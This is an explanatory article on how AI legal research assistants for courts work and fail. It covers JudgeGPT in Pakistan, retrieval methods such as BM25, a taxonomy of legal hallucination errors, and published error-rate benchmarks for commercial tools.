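# AI legal assistants for judges: how reliable they are and how courts supervise them

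## How a court's AI legal assistant answers a judge's question

An AI legal assistant for judges is a program that answers legal questions or drafts legal text for a judge or court employee, and leaves the decision of the case to the judge. Typically, a search engine searches past court decisions and statutes, and a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT, trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text) writes an answer from the results. Courts in South Korea, the United States, India, Vietnam and England have tried or adopted tools of this kind. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash built one, JudgeGPT, with Pakistan's judiciary for the country's trial courts, and describe it in detail in *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026).

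### What judges look up

To decide a dispute, a judge needs to know what the law requires on the contested points. Some of that law is in statutes. In common-law countries such as England, the United States and Pakistan, much of the rest is in earlier court decisions, or precedents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes following a precedent, where the earlier case and the present one are the same, from arguing by analogy, where they are merely similar. When two cases count as "the same" is an old philosophical problem, and a search engine has to approximate the answer by comparing texts.

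A decision from a higher court in a judge's own hierarchy is binding, so the judge must follow it. A decision from another province, or from a court of equal rank, is persuasive, so the judge may follow it if the reasoning is convincing. In Pakistan, district courts sit below the provincial High Courts, which sit below the Supreme Court, and rulings from the upper two tiers are binding or highly persuasive for a trial judge. The main purpose of a legal search is to find the controlling authority, which is the statute or higher-court decision that a judge in a given court must follow on the point in question. A search that misses it has failed, even if it returns other interesting judgments.

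Judges in civil-law countries such as France and Germany start from codes. A single earlier decision is traditionally not binding, but a settled line of decisions carries weight under the doctrine of *jurisprudence constante*. Scholars have long claimed that civil law and common law are converging, and *The Emergence of Binding Precedent* (Liu, 2023) points to a shift in civil-law systems from relying on settled lines of cases toward giving single precedents more recognition. A searchable collection of judgments is therefore useful in both traditions, though a civil-law judge will usually want the right article of the code first.

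In the United States, judges hand much of this work to law clerks, who are often recent law graduates, and in some courts to research attorneys, who are staff lawyers and may serve several judges. The Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020) covers research, legal memoranda, jury instructions, orders and opinions, and has a separate part on checking citations. Trial-court clerks also attend hearings and settlement conferences, according to NAICJA's *Tribal Court Guide to Judicial Clerkships* (2022), a guide for the courts of Native American tribes. Judges rely heavily on this work, and *Writing for the Court* (2018), an article of advice for clerks, warns that research and drafting carry the greatest risk of embarrassing the judge, since some of the resulting opinions become binding precedent.

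For every 100,000 people, the European Union has 22 judges and Pakistan has fewer than 2, and judges in Pakistan's district courts get little help with research and drafting. Before they received any AI tool, the judges who joined the JudgeGPT project reported spending about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments.

### Chatbots and prediction software

A general chatbot that does not search for sources writes from statistical patterns learned in training. Asked for a precedent on late rent, it can produce a plausible case name, year and page number for a case that does not exist. *Augmented Question-guided Retrieval (AQgR) of Indian Case Law* (Vishnuprabha, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025) lists this problem along with two others: the model's knowledge goes out of date, and the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Many chatbots can now search the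 web, so a court's tool differs mainly in the collection it searches and the court's control over that collection.

A legal assistant returns text and sources. Prediction software instead takes facts about a defendant or a case, such as age, charge and earlier convictions, and estimates the chance of an outcome, such as the defendant reoffending or a claim succeeding. Much of the research on algorithms in courts compares such predictions with the decisions of human judges. The two kinds of tool work differently, but judges' uses of them can overlap. In one anonymized query to JudgeGPT, a judge described two brothers' dispute over a family business and asked what the fate of the case should be.

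### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines search with a language model. Researchers at Meta introduced it in 2020, according to *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025). JudgeGPT uses it with a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family.

Before judges could use the tool, Mehmood and colleagues gathered 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes for it to search. Of the opinions, 2,670 come from the Supreme Court of Pakistan, 7,539 from the Lahore High Court and 8,627 from the High Court of Sindh. The other 109,456, about 85 percent, come from easylaw.ai, a database that Pakistani judges commonly use when drafting judgments. The opinions run from 1900 to 2024, so the tool cannot retrieve a later ruling until someone adds it.

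The developers then cut every document into chunks of roughly 1,000 tokens. A token is the unit of text a language model processes, either a word or a piece of one, and 1,000 tokens fill about two pages. Adjacent chunks share 128 tokens, so a sentence cut off in one chunk will usually appear whole in the neighboring one. A judgment of 20,000 words yields about thirty chunks. The search engine indexes and ranks these chunks, so it can find one part of a judgment and miss the part that qualifies it.

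When a judge asks a question, JudgeGPT writes its own search terms based on it. The retriever then scores the passages against those terms using a keyword formula called BM25 and selects the ten with the highest scores. The software appends these passages, about 10,000 tokens in total, to the judge's question and sends everything to the language model. The system has to select passages because the model can process only 128,000 tokens at once, roughly 250 pages, including the recent conversation.

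The model also receives a system prompt with every question, a set of standing instructions that judges can neither see nor edit. The developers use it to describe the model's role as a legal assistant to a Pakistani judge, list its tasks (research, summarization, drafting, translation and administrative work), and tell it to "make sure to only cite cases given to you." This instruction lowers the chance of an invented citation but can't rule one out, because the model produces text in the same way with or without it. The prompt also permits answers based on "current Pakistan law" in general, and the model draws on its training as well as on the ten passages retrieved from judgments, so a sentence in the answer may come from either source.

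The judge can check the assistant's answer through its footnotes, each of which opens the source text of a retrieved passage. This makes it quick to check what the tool found, but it doesn't help with a judgment that the retriever missed. For this reason, *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) treats the first retrieval step as critical to everything that follows.

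### How BM25 ranks passages

BM25 (the letters stand for "best matching") grew out of research on probabilistic search in the 1970s and 1980s and remains a standard method. For a query *Q* and a passage *D*, a common version of the score is

$$
\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{t\in Q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}
$$

$$
\text{IDF}(t)=\ln\frac{N-n(t)+0.5}{n(t)+0.5}
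$$

The sum runs over the search terms *t*, and a term that does not occur in the passage adds nothing. IDF, the inverse document frequency, measures how rare a term is. *N* is the number of passages in the collection, and *n(t)* is the number that contain the term. In a teaching example from Northeastern University's *TF-IDF and Okapi BM25*, "president" occurs in 40,000 documents and "lincoln" in 300, so a match on "lincoln" counts for much more.

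The fraction accounts for repetition. *f(t,D)* is the number of times the term occurs in the passage. Each additional occurrence raises the score by less, and the fraction never exceeds *k*₁ + 1. It has this ceiling because repetition is only evidence of what a passage is about, and after several mentions, another adds little. The constant *k*₁ sets how fast the effect levels off. The remaining part corrects for length, since a long text contains more of every word. |*D*| is the length of the passage, avgdl is the average length in the collection, and *b* is the strength of the correction, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Typical values are *k*₁ = 1.2 and *b* = 0.75. The length correction matters little when chunks are nearly equal in size, as in JudgeGPT.

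An invented example shows how the formula can go wrong. A trial judge asks whether a landlord can evict a tenant who pays the rent late, and the tool searches for "evict," "tenant" and "rent" in a collection of 100,000 passages, all of average length. The controlling Supreme Court judgment settles this point, but it refers to the "ejectment" of a "lessee." Its key passage uses "rent" six times but never uses "evict" or "tenant." A High Court ruling on a different question, who bears the costs of an eviction suit, uses all three search terms.

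| Search term | Passages containing it | IDF | Costs ruling: occurrences | Costs ruling: points | Controlling judgment: occurrences | Controlling judgment: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| evict | 500 | 5.29 | 2 | 7.28 | 0 | 0 |
| tenant | 4,000 | 3.18 | 3 | 4.99 | 0 | 0 |
| rent | 5,000 | 2.94 | 1 | 2.94 | 6 | 5.40 |
| Total | | | | 15.2 | | 5.4 |

The irrelevant ruling scores nearly three times as high as the controlling judgment. The controlling judgment would still score lower if it mentioned rent more often, because that word can add at most 2.2 × 2.94, or about 6.5 points, while any passage that contains "evict" and "tenant" once each already has 8.5. If the collection has ten such passages, the controlling judgment drops out of the top ten and never reaches the language model. This is close to certain in a collection with 500 passages on eviction. The formula also doesn't account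 for the rank of the court.

The judge may not notice that the search has missed a case, because the passages it does find are real and on the right subject. *BriefMe* (2025), which presents a set of test tasks built around legal briefs, reviewed 80 results in which two retrievers had both missed the target case. In more than 75 percent of them, both had still found at least one case on a similar topic.

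Better search terms can correct the ranking. Suppose the tool adds "ejectment" (found in 300 passages) and "lessee" (in 1,500), and the controlling passage contains the first three times and the second twice. The passage's score rises from 5.4 to 20.3, well above that of the costs ruling. *When Rules Learn* (2026) proposes this kind of expansion, with synonyms and legal variants, for Chinese case law. JudgeGPT composes its own search terms, which could have the same effect if the model produces the word the court used.

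### Search by meaning

The main alternative to keyword search compares meanings. A separate model converts each passage into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. When the judge asks a question, the same model converts it too, and the system returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. "Evict a tenant" and "ejectment of a lessee" should have similar embeddings even though they share no important word.

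Embeddings lose detail. Vishnuprabha and colleagues point out that a 1,000-word statement of facts and a 20,000-word judgment both become lists of numbers of the same length, which loses much of the judgment's content. Cutting judgments into chunks reduces this problem. Embeddings can also work poorly on formulaic writing. *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (2025) examines text from the Court of Justice of the European Union, where later judgments repeat earlier ones almost word for word. For some queries, BM25 put every cited passage in its top five results, while a general-purpose embedding model put none there. An embedding model with further training on the task performed better than BM25 overall.

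Comparisons on other legal material give conflicting results. On a Chinese case-retrieval test, *When Rules Learn* reports higher average recall (the share of relevant cases found) for BM25 than for three embedding models, two of which had extra training on legal text. On Korean questions about statutes, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) finds the reverse, which it attributes to the gap between users' words and the wording of the law. The most likely explanation is the vocabulary of the queries, since keyword search suits case descriptions written in a court's own language but not questions in everyday language. Judges' queries fall somewhere in between, because judges know the legal terms but not always the ones a particular court chose.

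A third comparison, in *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026), found almost no difference in average accuracy on legal tasks, which was 37.1 percent with BM25 and 36.8 percent with embeddings. This evidence is limited because the comparison measured the final answers of small language models, and better passages may do little to help models that fail most of the time.

Neither method reliably finds cases that raise the same legal issue on different facts. Vishnuprabha and colleagues give the example of a member of parliament convicted under a law against gangsters and a man convicted of a sexual offense against a child. The facts are unrelated, but both cases raise the question of when a higher court should suspend a sentence during an appeal. To find such matches, they use a language model to turn the facts into legal questions, then search with those questions. The method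 reached a mean average precision of 0.36, compared with an earlier best of 0.1573, on a scale from 0 to 1 where scores are higher when relevant judgments appear nearer the top. But they searched only 50 judgments selected from a dataset of about 2,800, which makes the task much easier, so the size of the gain is unclear from these two figures.

Newer systems combine search methods. *Rhetorical-Role-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Legal Question Answering over Indian Supreme Court Judgments* (2026) describes one that divides judgments by the function of each part, so that a search can separate the court's reasoning from, for example, a losing party's argument. It then searches by both keyword and meaning, and another model reorders the results. In criminal law, its answers scored 0.95 or more for faithfulness to the retrieved passages, but the passages scored only 0.38 to 0.44 for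 relevance to the question. Language models assigned these scores, without review by lawyers. *Legal-R1* (2026) lets the model search in several steps, and its ranking takes the authority of statutes into account.

How far such refinements can go is disputed. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that better embeddings and extra search stages will not close the gap, because similarity between texts does not show whether a rule was in force on a given date or which institution gives it authority. The argument is persuasive for systems that rank by similarity alone, but less so for systems whose retriever also uses dates, courts and later reversals recorded in the database.

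### The main design choices

A court has to decide who runs the model. JudgeGPT combines a commercial model from OpenAI with a document collection and system prompt made for Pakistan. CourtNav, from the Indian organization Adalat AI, lets a judge find passages in a long case file by voice, and its speech recognition, search and document viewer all run on the court's own infrastructure (Khadloya, Juvekar and colleagues, *CourtNav*, 2026). A vendor's model is usually stronger, and the court doesn't need the hardware to run it. A model on the court's own machines keeps sealed records and unfinished rulings inside the building, but it will often be small, and small models vary a great deal. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* found that one model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) gave unusable output 16.4 percent of the time, while another with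 7 billion almost never did.

An AI legal assistant can search a closed database or the open web. With a closed database, the court can list what the tool searches and identify what is missing, but someone has to keep the collection current. The open web includes very recent rulings, but the court can't know everything the tool might find there, which could include superseded statutes, commentary of uneven quality and documents containing invented cases.

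Designers also have to decide what the assistant does when the search finds nothing useful. A ranking nearly always has a top ten, however poor the matches, and a model can still write a fluent answer from ten weak passages. CourtNav is designed to show the judge a short list to choose from or withhold the answer when its confidence is low or the candidate passages conflict, and to give no answer when it retrieves nothing relevant. As a result, it will sometimes refuse a question that the file does answer.

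CourtNav can be this cautious because its task is narrow. It searches a single case file, whereas JudgeGPT searches the law, and it usually responds by scrolling to the passage and highlighting it. Lawyers who tried it on 15 documents of 50 to 350 pages took an average of 6 seconds to reach a passage they had described, compared with 200 seconds in an ordinary PDF reader. Keyword search did well on statutes and party names, embeddings helped with paraphrases but missed exact citations, and combining the two worked best. CourtNav also writes some text of its own. When asked for a summary, it shows a prepared synopsis with links to the source paragraphs. Khadloya and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval does not eliminate the risk of false statements.

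The last choice is whether the tool only does research or also summarizes and drafts. JudgeGPT does all three, and the queries that Mehmood and colleagues reproduce show how different the tasks are. One judge asked whether a plaintiff must appear in person when filing a new suit in family court. This is a research question, so the judge depends on the retriever to find the right authority. Another judge pasted in an order of the High Court of Sindh and asked for a summary. Because this judge already has the source, the search of past judgments matters little, and the judge can check the summary against the order.

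Drafting requests vary more in how much they leave to the model. A judge may ask it only to correct the grammar of a finished judgment, without changing the legal content. A judge who has already reached a conclusion may ask it to rewrite an order in light of a named Peshawar ruling and to stress the cut-off date that follows from that ruling. A judge can also supply the facts and ask for an opinion, and then the model provides the reasons as well as the wording. Mehmood and colleagues class such requests as "substantive AI delegation" and count them separately from those in which the judge has already decided the outcome. To check a draft opinion of this kind, a judge has to verify the citations and also work out whether the court would have reasoned the same way without the model.

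## The kinds of wrong answer and where they arise

Legal AI assistants are best known for inventing cases, but they can also mislead a judge while citing only real ones. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked three commercial research tools (Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI) 202 legal questions and checked the answers by hand. The tests date from spring 2024, so they are better evidence of the kinds of error than of current error rates.

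### Eight kinds of error

A fabricated citation refers to a decision or statute that does not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers who had used ChatGPT cited "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines," a decision no court made. Tools also invent legislation. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese legal research reports, includes a report that relied on a "Public Data Management Regulation," which the checking software could not match to any real law.

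A misgrounded citation refers to a real source that does not support the statement it is cited for. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender gives the example of asking Westlaw's or LexisNexis's AI whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. The tool might report that the state's courts are split and cite a case that contains no such ruling. The statement can still be true. An answer that correctly says the Constitution protects same-sex marriage is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning.

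Some wrong answers misstate the holding, or what the court decided. In *Doo v. Packwood*, a lower court found that a ban on running a grocery store in a building was unenforceable, and a California appeals court reversed that finding. Westlaw's tool reported the lower court's finding as the result.

Some answers rely on overruled or amended law. For example, *Arturo D.* let police search a car for a driver's papers, and Lexis+ AI presented that rule as good law while citing the decision that overruled it. Other answers confuse courts or jurisdictions. Westlaw's tool produced an answer in which Nebraska's Supreme Court had reversed the U.S. Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

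A tool can also present a party's argument, or a dissent, as the court's ruling. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but the judgment was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the game's maker.

A tool accepts a false premise when it treats a mistake in the question as true. Justice Ginsburg joined the majority in the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage, but when Ask Practical Law AI was asked why she dissented, it did not correct the mistake and added other false information about the case.

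Finally, an answer can omit the controlling authority. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. The ordinary limit is 30 days, but another part of the same rule allows 60 when a federal agency is a party. A tool can cite the ordinary limit, which is real law, and wrongly answer yes. A litigant who relies on that answer may give up after 30 days, with about a month left to appeal.

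### Errors that start in the database

JudgeGPT's database lacks rulings made after 2024, but a database can also have gaps in older material. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, extracted 27,949 distinct citations from U.S. federal appeal briefs and found that 2,854, about a tenth, were missing from CourtListener, a large free database. Most of the missing citations used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering.

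Overruled judgments are a harder problem, because the text of a judgment does not change when a higher court overrules it, and a keyword search still ranks it as highly as before. The change appears only in later decisions and in a citator, a record of how later courts have treated each case. Commercial publishers have kept citators for decades, but CourtListener does not yet have one. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Free Law Project, which runs CourtListener, is building one. A court that assembles its own database also needs a citator and someone to keep it current.

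A language model can check citations less reliably with an incomplete record than with no record. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether language models could catch answers that cited replaced documents. For 24 replacements, the researchers deleted the entry from the amendment record, so that the old document appeared to be in force. Given only the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations. Given the faulty record as well, it caught 1, while GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. Warning these three models that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches. The documents were technical standards for the internet, so the figures may not carry over to judgments, but a citator with missing entries creates the same situation.

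Courts often have to apply an old version of a statute to past events, and a database with only the current text will return the wrong version. Publishers also need time to work amendments into the full text, and automating that step is risky. Shah and colleagues cite research in which language models produced an exactly correct text for 50 percent of single amendments and 21 percent of chains of amendments.

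False material can also enter a database. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached the invented Varghese opinion to the ruling that punished the lawyers. Westlaw and Lexis at first imported the opinion's full text, with links to other invented cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Within days they removed the text and added disclaimers. By June 2026, Lexis had put warnings on 889 decisions that discuss suspected AI fabrications. A court tool that copies such decisions without the warnings could pick up a fabricated citation from a genuine judgment.

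### Errors from the search, the model and the question

Magesh and colleagues compared the documents each tool retrieved with the answer it gave, and inferred the likely causes of each error. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, but only 20 percent of those from Westlaw's tool. Reasoning errors contributed to 61 percent of the hallucinated answers from Westlaw's tool. An error can have more than one cause, and these shares are estimates because the researchers could not see inside the systems.

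Search tools often retrieve the wrong source because its wording resembles the question's. Lexis+ AI, for example, relied on a source about "moral turpitude" when asked about the unrelated "moral wrong doctrine," which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases. In other cases, finding the right source requires legal analysis first. When asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the real issue was negligence.

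Poor retrieval also leads to more hallucinations, according to *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), which separates retrieval failures from reasoning failures and hallucinations. With a better retriever, retrieval errors fell sharply, and the language model accounted for a larger share of the remaining errors.

Models have particular trouble when the law they are asked about does not exist. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) examined 16 cases in which Westlaw's AI wrongly reported that a state lets employers make voluntary contributions to a state fund. In Alabama and Florida, the tool cited rules on how to appeal a rate decision. Elsewhere it cited general provisions on calculating rates and wrote that they "suggest" or "imply" such a right.

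A model can also misread a judgment because it has only part of the text. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as in force, and cited the judgment that had struck the law down. The tool took the description from the parts of the judgment that set out the facts and the analysis. Splitting judgments into chunks makes this error more likely.

Models sometimes apply the wrong version of a law. A model may apply a rule that the legislature changed after the model's training ended, or it may apply the new rule to events that the old one still governs. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, wrote 312 questions on German statutes to test for both errors. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) found a strong bias toward newer law, and simple hints about which version applies improved accuracy substantially. This suggests that the models often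 had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it. Prior and colleagues recommend that the software identify the date of the facts and exclude every version of the law not in force then.

With case law, the model has to identify when one decision has overruled another. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) found that models did worse on older cases, even though every decision in the test explicitly overruled a precedent. Newer models may do better.

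Errors can also start with the user's question. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that, for people without lawyers, the most likely and most worrying outcome is that a model adopts their mistaken ideas about the law. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) found that questions written from a legal expert's perspective generally led to fewer hallucinations than those written from a citizen's or a civil officer's. Judges have the expert's vocabulary, but they can still repeat a false premise from a party's brief. The evidence on this risk is mixed, since Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often corrected the false premises that Magesh and colleagues gave them.

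Several causes can combine in one wrong answer. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The search found a real case called *Luther v. Locke*, probably because of the name, and the tool presented it as Wilgarten's work. Another judge had written the opinion, and it was not notable.

### What a link to the source reveals

How much a link to the retrieved text, such as JudgeGPT's footnotes, helps a judge depends on the error.

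| Error | Usual origin | What the judge sees on opening the link |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | Language model | No source, or a different case |
| Misgrounded citation | Retriever or language model | A passage that does not support the statement |
| Misstated holding | Language model, or a chunk without the outcome | The error, if the judge reads far enough |
| Overruled or amended law | Database or language model | A text that looks valid, unless the database marks it |
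| Wrong court or jurisdiction | Retriever or language model | The name of the court, which the judge must compare with the court hierarchy |
| Argument or dissent presented as the ruling | Language model, or a chunk without the speaker's name | The error, if the passage shows who is speaking |
| False premise accepted | User's question and language model | Often nothing about the premise |
| Controlling authority omitted | Retriever or database | Nothing |

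LexisNexis once advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations." Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, would meet that standard. A real link and a positive citator symbol can make a wrong answer more convincing. One Lexis+ AI answer gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as the current test for abortion restrictions, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. The answer linked to a different case that describes *Casey*. That case was real, no court had overturned it, and it carried a positive citator symbol.

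A missing citation can also be a sign of error. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any case with a warning flag. The overruled law would then stay in the answer without a citation, so the statements most likely to be false would be the hardest to check.

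Omissions are the hardest errors to see. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026), who works at a New York appeals court, distinguishes them from errors of commission, which are present in the text. A reader can check a quotation or a holding against the record, but nothing in the answer points to a missing authority. Williams concludes that the only way to find it is to redo the research. This is slightly too strong for a contested case, because the opposing party has a strong incentive to cite the missing authority. It holds fully when the other side has no lawyer or when the judge researches a point that neither side raised.

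### Hallucination as a lack of legal warrant

Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that researchers should evaluate legal hallucination as a failure of "legal warrant" rather than as factual inaccuracy or citation failure. They look at each statement that could affect what the user does, along with the authority behind it and the legal context, such as the court, the date and the stage of the case. A statement has warrant if the authority exists, supports the statement, applies in that context, is current, and has the legal status the answer gives it. For example, an answer that applies the 30-day appeal rule to a case against a federal agency lacks warrant because the rule, though real and current, doesn't apply to such cases.

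They grade the tool's response separately. Depending on the legal authority available, a tool should answer, narrow its answer, ask for a missing fact, warn the user, correct a premise or decline. A tool that refuses to discuss the appeal deadline makes no false statement, but it still fails because it could have given the 60-day rule.

Magesh and colleagues use a simpler definition, under which an answer is a hallucination if it makes a false statement or falsely asserts that a source supports a statement. Taranukhin and Shwartz's examples show how close the two definitions are. They wrote three short answers to each of six legal questions. One answer to each question applies a default rule or accepts the user's premise, and five of these six lack warrant. All five would also count as hallucinations under the simpler definition. Three are plainly false: that the litigant has 30 days, that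 *Casey* still controls, and that Ginsburg dissented. The other two make claims about deadlines in housing and bankruptcy cases without supporting authority. Magesh and colleagues already treat citations to overruled cases, or to cases from the wrong jurisdiction, as misgrounded.

The warrant test is a greater improvement over narrower measures. In computer science, an answer usually counts as grounded if it matches the documents the system retrieved, whatever their authority. A faithful summary of an overruled judgment is grounded in this sense but lacks warrant. The warrant test's separate conditions also help developers find the cause of an error. An outdated rule suggests that dates are missing from the database, and a misranked court suggests that information about the court hierarchy is missing.

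Taranukhin and Shwartz acknowledge that their examples show only that graders can apply the labels, not how often real tools fail. They also accept that their case weakens if the warrant test rarely changes the result of an evaluation. Another objection is the time required, which they estimate at 125 to 250 hours of expert work for a test of 250 questions. To mark an answer as too broad, a grader must also already know the exception it left out. A judge with a new question can't look that up in advance, as test writers can. The simpler definition is enough for counting wrong answers, as long as "support" includes legal authority. The warrant conditions are more useful as a checklist.

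### The kinds that appear in court filings

Liu and colleagues at Princeton University based their five-category taxonomy on errors in real court filings. The first category is the nonexistent citation, such as "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)," which a plaintiff without a lawyer cited in Nevada. Another is the case name mismatch, where the name and the reference number belong to different cases. For example, a lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. The other categories are a wrong page number, a false quotation from a real case, and a real case that does not support the point it is cited for. The example for wrong page numbers is weak because the lawyer gave no page number.

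One filing often contains several kinds of error. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases for *Mata v. Avianca*.

The Princeton taxonomy has no category for outdated law, the wrong court or omitted authority, but at least two of these errors occur in practice. Charlotin lists a repealed law among the errors in a 2025 Colorado case, along with four fabricated and four misrepresented decisions. Williams cites a New York judge who said a major problem in AI-generated filings is "jurisdictional slippage," such as ignoring controlling decisions of the state's appeals court.

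Filings are an imperfect guide to the errors a court's own assistant will make. Many come from people who used a general chatbot, which is more likely to invent a case than a tool that searches a judgment database. Filings also show only the errors that someone noticed. A clerk can catch a fabricated case by looking it up, but may never notice that a precedent is missing.

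## Error rates measured in tests of legal research tools

Published error rates for legal AI range from about 1 percent to 88 percent. Better technology explains part of the range, but researchers also measure errors differently. Some report a claim-level error rate, the share of individual statements that are wrong or unsupported. Others report an answer-level error rate, the share of answers that contain at least one such statement. The choice of questions, grader and reference material also affects the result, sometimes more than the choice of model.

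### Early history: chatbots without search

In *Large Legal Fictions*, the first large measurement, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested four chatbots that had no database to search: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They sampled 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the U.S. federal courts and ran more than 800,000 queries about them in all. For nine of the fourteen tasks, such as naming the author of an opinion or saying whether the court affirmed or reversed, they could compare the answers with existing records. On these tasks, GPT-4 hallucinated 58 percent of the time and Llama 2 88 percent.

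No records exist for checking answers to harder questions, such as what a case's central holding was, so the researchers asked each model the same question twice, with some randomness in the output, and counted contradictions. Two contradictory answers can't both be right, but a model can repeat the same mistake, so this method gives only a minimum error rate. For central holdings, that minimum was 63 percent. When asked whether two Supreme Court decisions agreed, the models did about as well as random guessing.

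These rates depend heavily on which cases are sampled, and most randomly chosen cases are obscure. The models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases and the most on district court cases. Among Supreme Court cases, three of the four models were much more accurate on roughly the most prominent tenth. A judge would probably have seen fewer errors than average when asking about a famous precedent and more when asking about a local ruling.

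Models have improved greatly since then, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, although prominent law firms were still filing hallucinated material in April 2026.

### Commercial research tools in 2024

In a 2025 journal article, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to tools that search a legal database. Of these, 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exam courses, 70 concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not later select only the ones that made the tools fail.

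The researchers sorted the answers by hand into three groups. Accurate answers were correct and cited valid sources, incomplete ones refused to answer or made a correct statement without a source, and the rest counted as hallucinated. Another grader relabeled 48 answers without seeing the original labels and agreed with 85.4 percent of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.77.

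| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% | 175 |

GPT-4 without a search step hallucinated more often than any of the three tools, so retrieval helped. The fifth column, calculated from the others, shows how much refusals can lower a tool's overall hallucination rate. Ask Practical Law AI has about the same rate as Lexis+ AI when every question is counted, but it gave no complete answer to most questions because it searches only practice articles written by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers. Nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination.

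The three tools did best on false-premise questions. The grading rule may have contributed, because for these questions alone the researchers also accepted a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources.

The companies' products have changed since the test. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon afterward. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and allowed a test only after the researchers had published their first results.

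### Later tests of commercial tools

Vals AI, an American company that tests AI systems, reported much more favorable results in *VLAIR* (October 2025). Law firms supplied 200 questions on U.S. law, with model answers. Three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with web search answered them in July 2025. Lawyers from a U.S. firm answered the same questions and could use any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who or what had produced it.

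The four AI products scored 74 to 78 percent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. On accuracy alone, the products scored 78 to 81 percent when they responded. The lawyers' accuracy score was 71 percent, according to a Business Wire press release about Alexi.

These accuracy scores are the share of available points a tool earned, not the share of its answers that were correct. Graders gave each answer 0 to 3 points, and an answer with the right conclusion but minor errors or omissions earned 2. A tool with 40 percent perfect answers and 60 percent slightly flawed ones would score 80 percent. Magesh and colleagues would count an answer with any false statement as hallucinated, so an accuracy score of 80 percent does not mean hallucinations fell to 20 percent.

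The scoring also penalized the lawyers for being brief. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organizations, they scored 18 percent because they left out most of the exceptions, while the AI products scored between 80 and 100 percent. But the lawyers had fewer zeros overall, and a zero meant an answer was missing or substantively wrong. For a judge who can fill in detail but must avoid a wrong conclusion, the number of zeros may matter more than the average score.

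ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialist products, but they scored 6 points higher for citing relevant and valid sources. Scores fell by an average of 14 points on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

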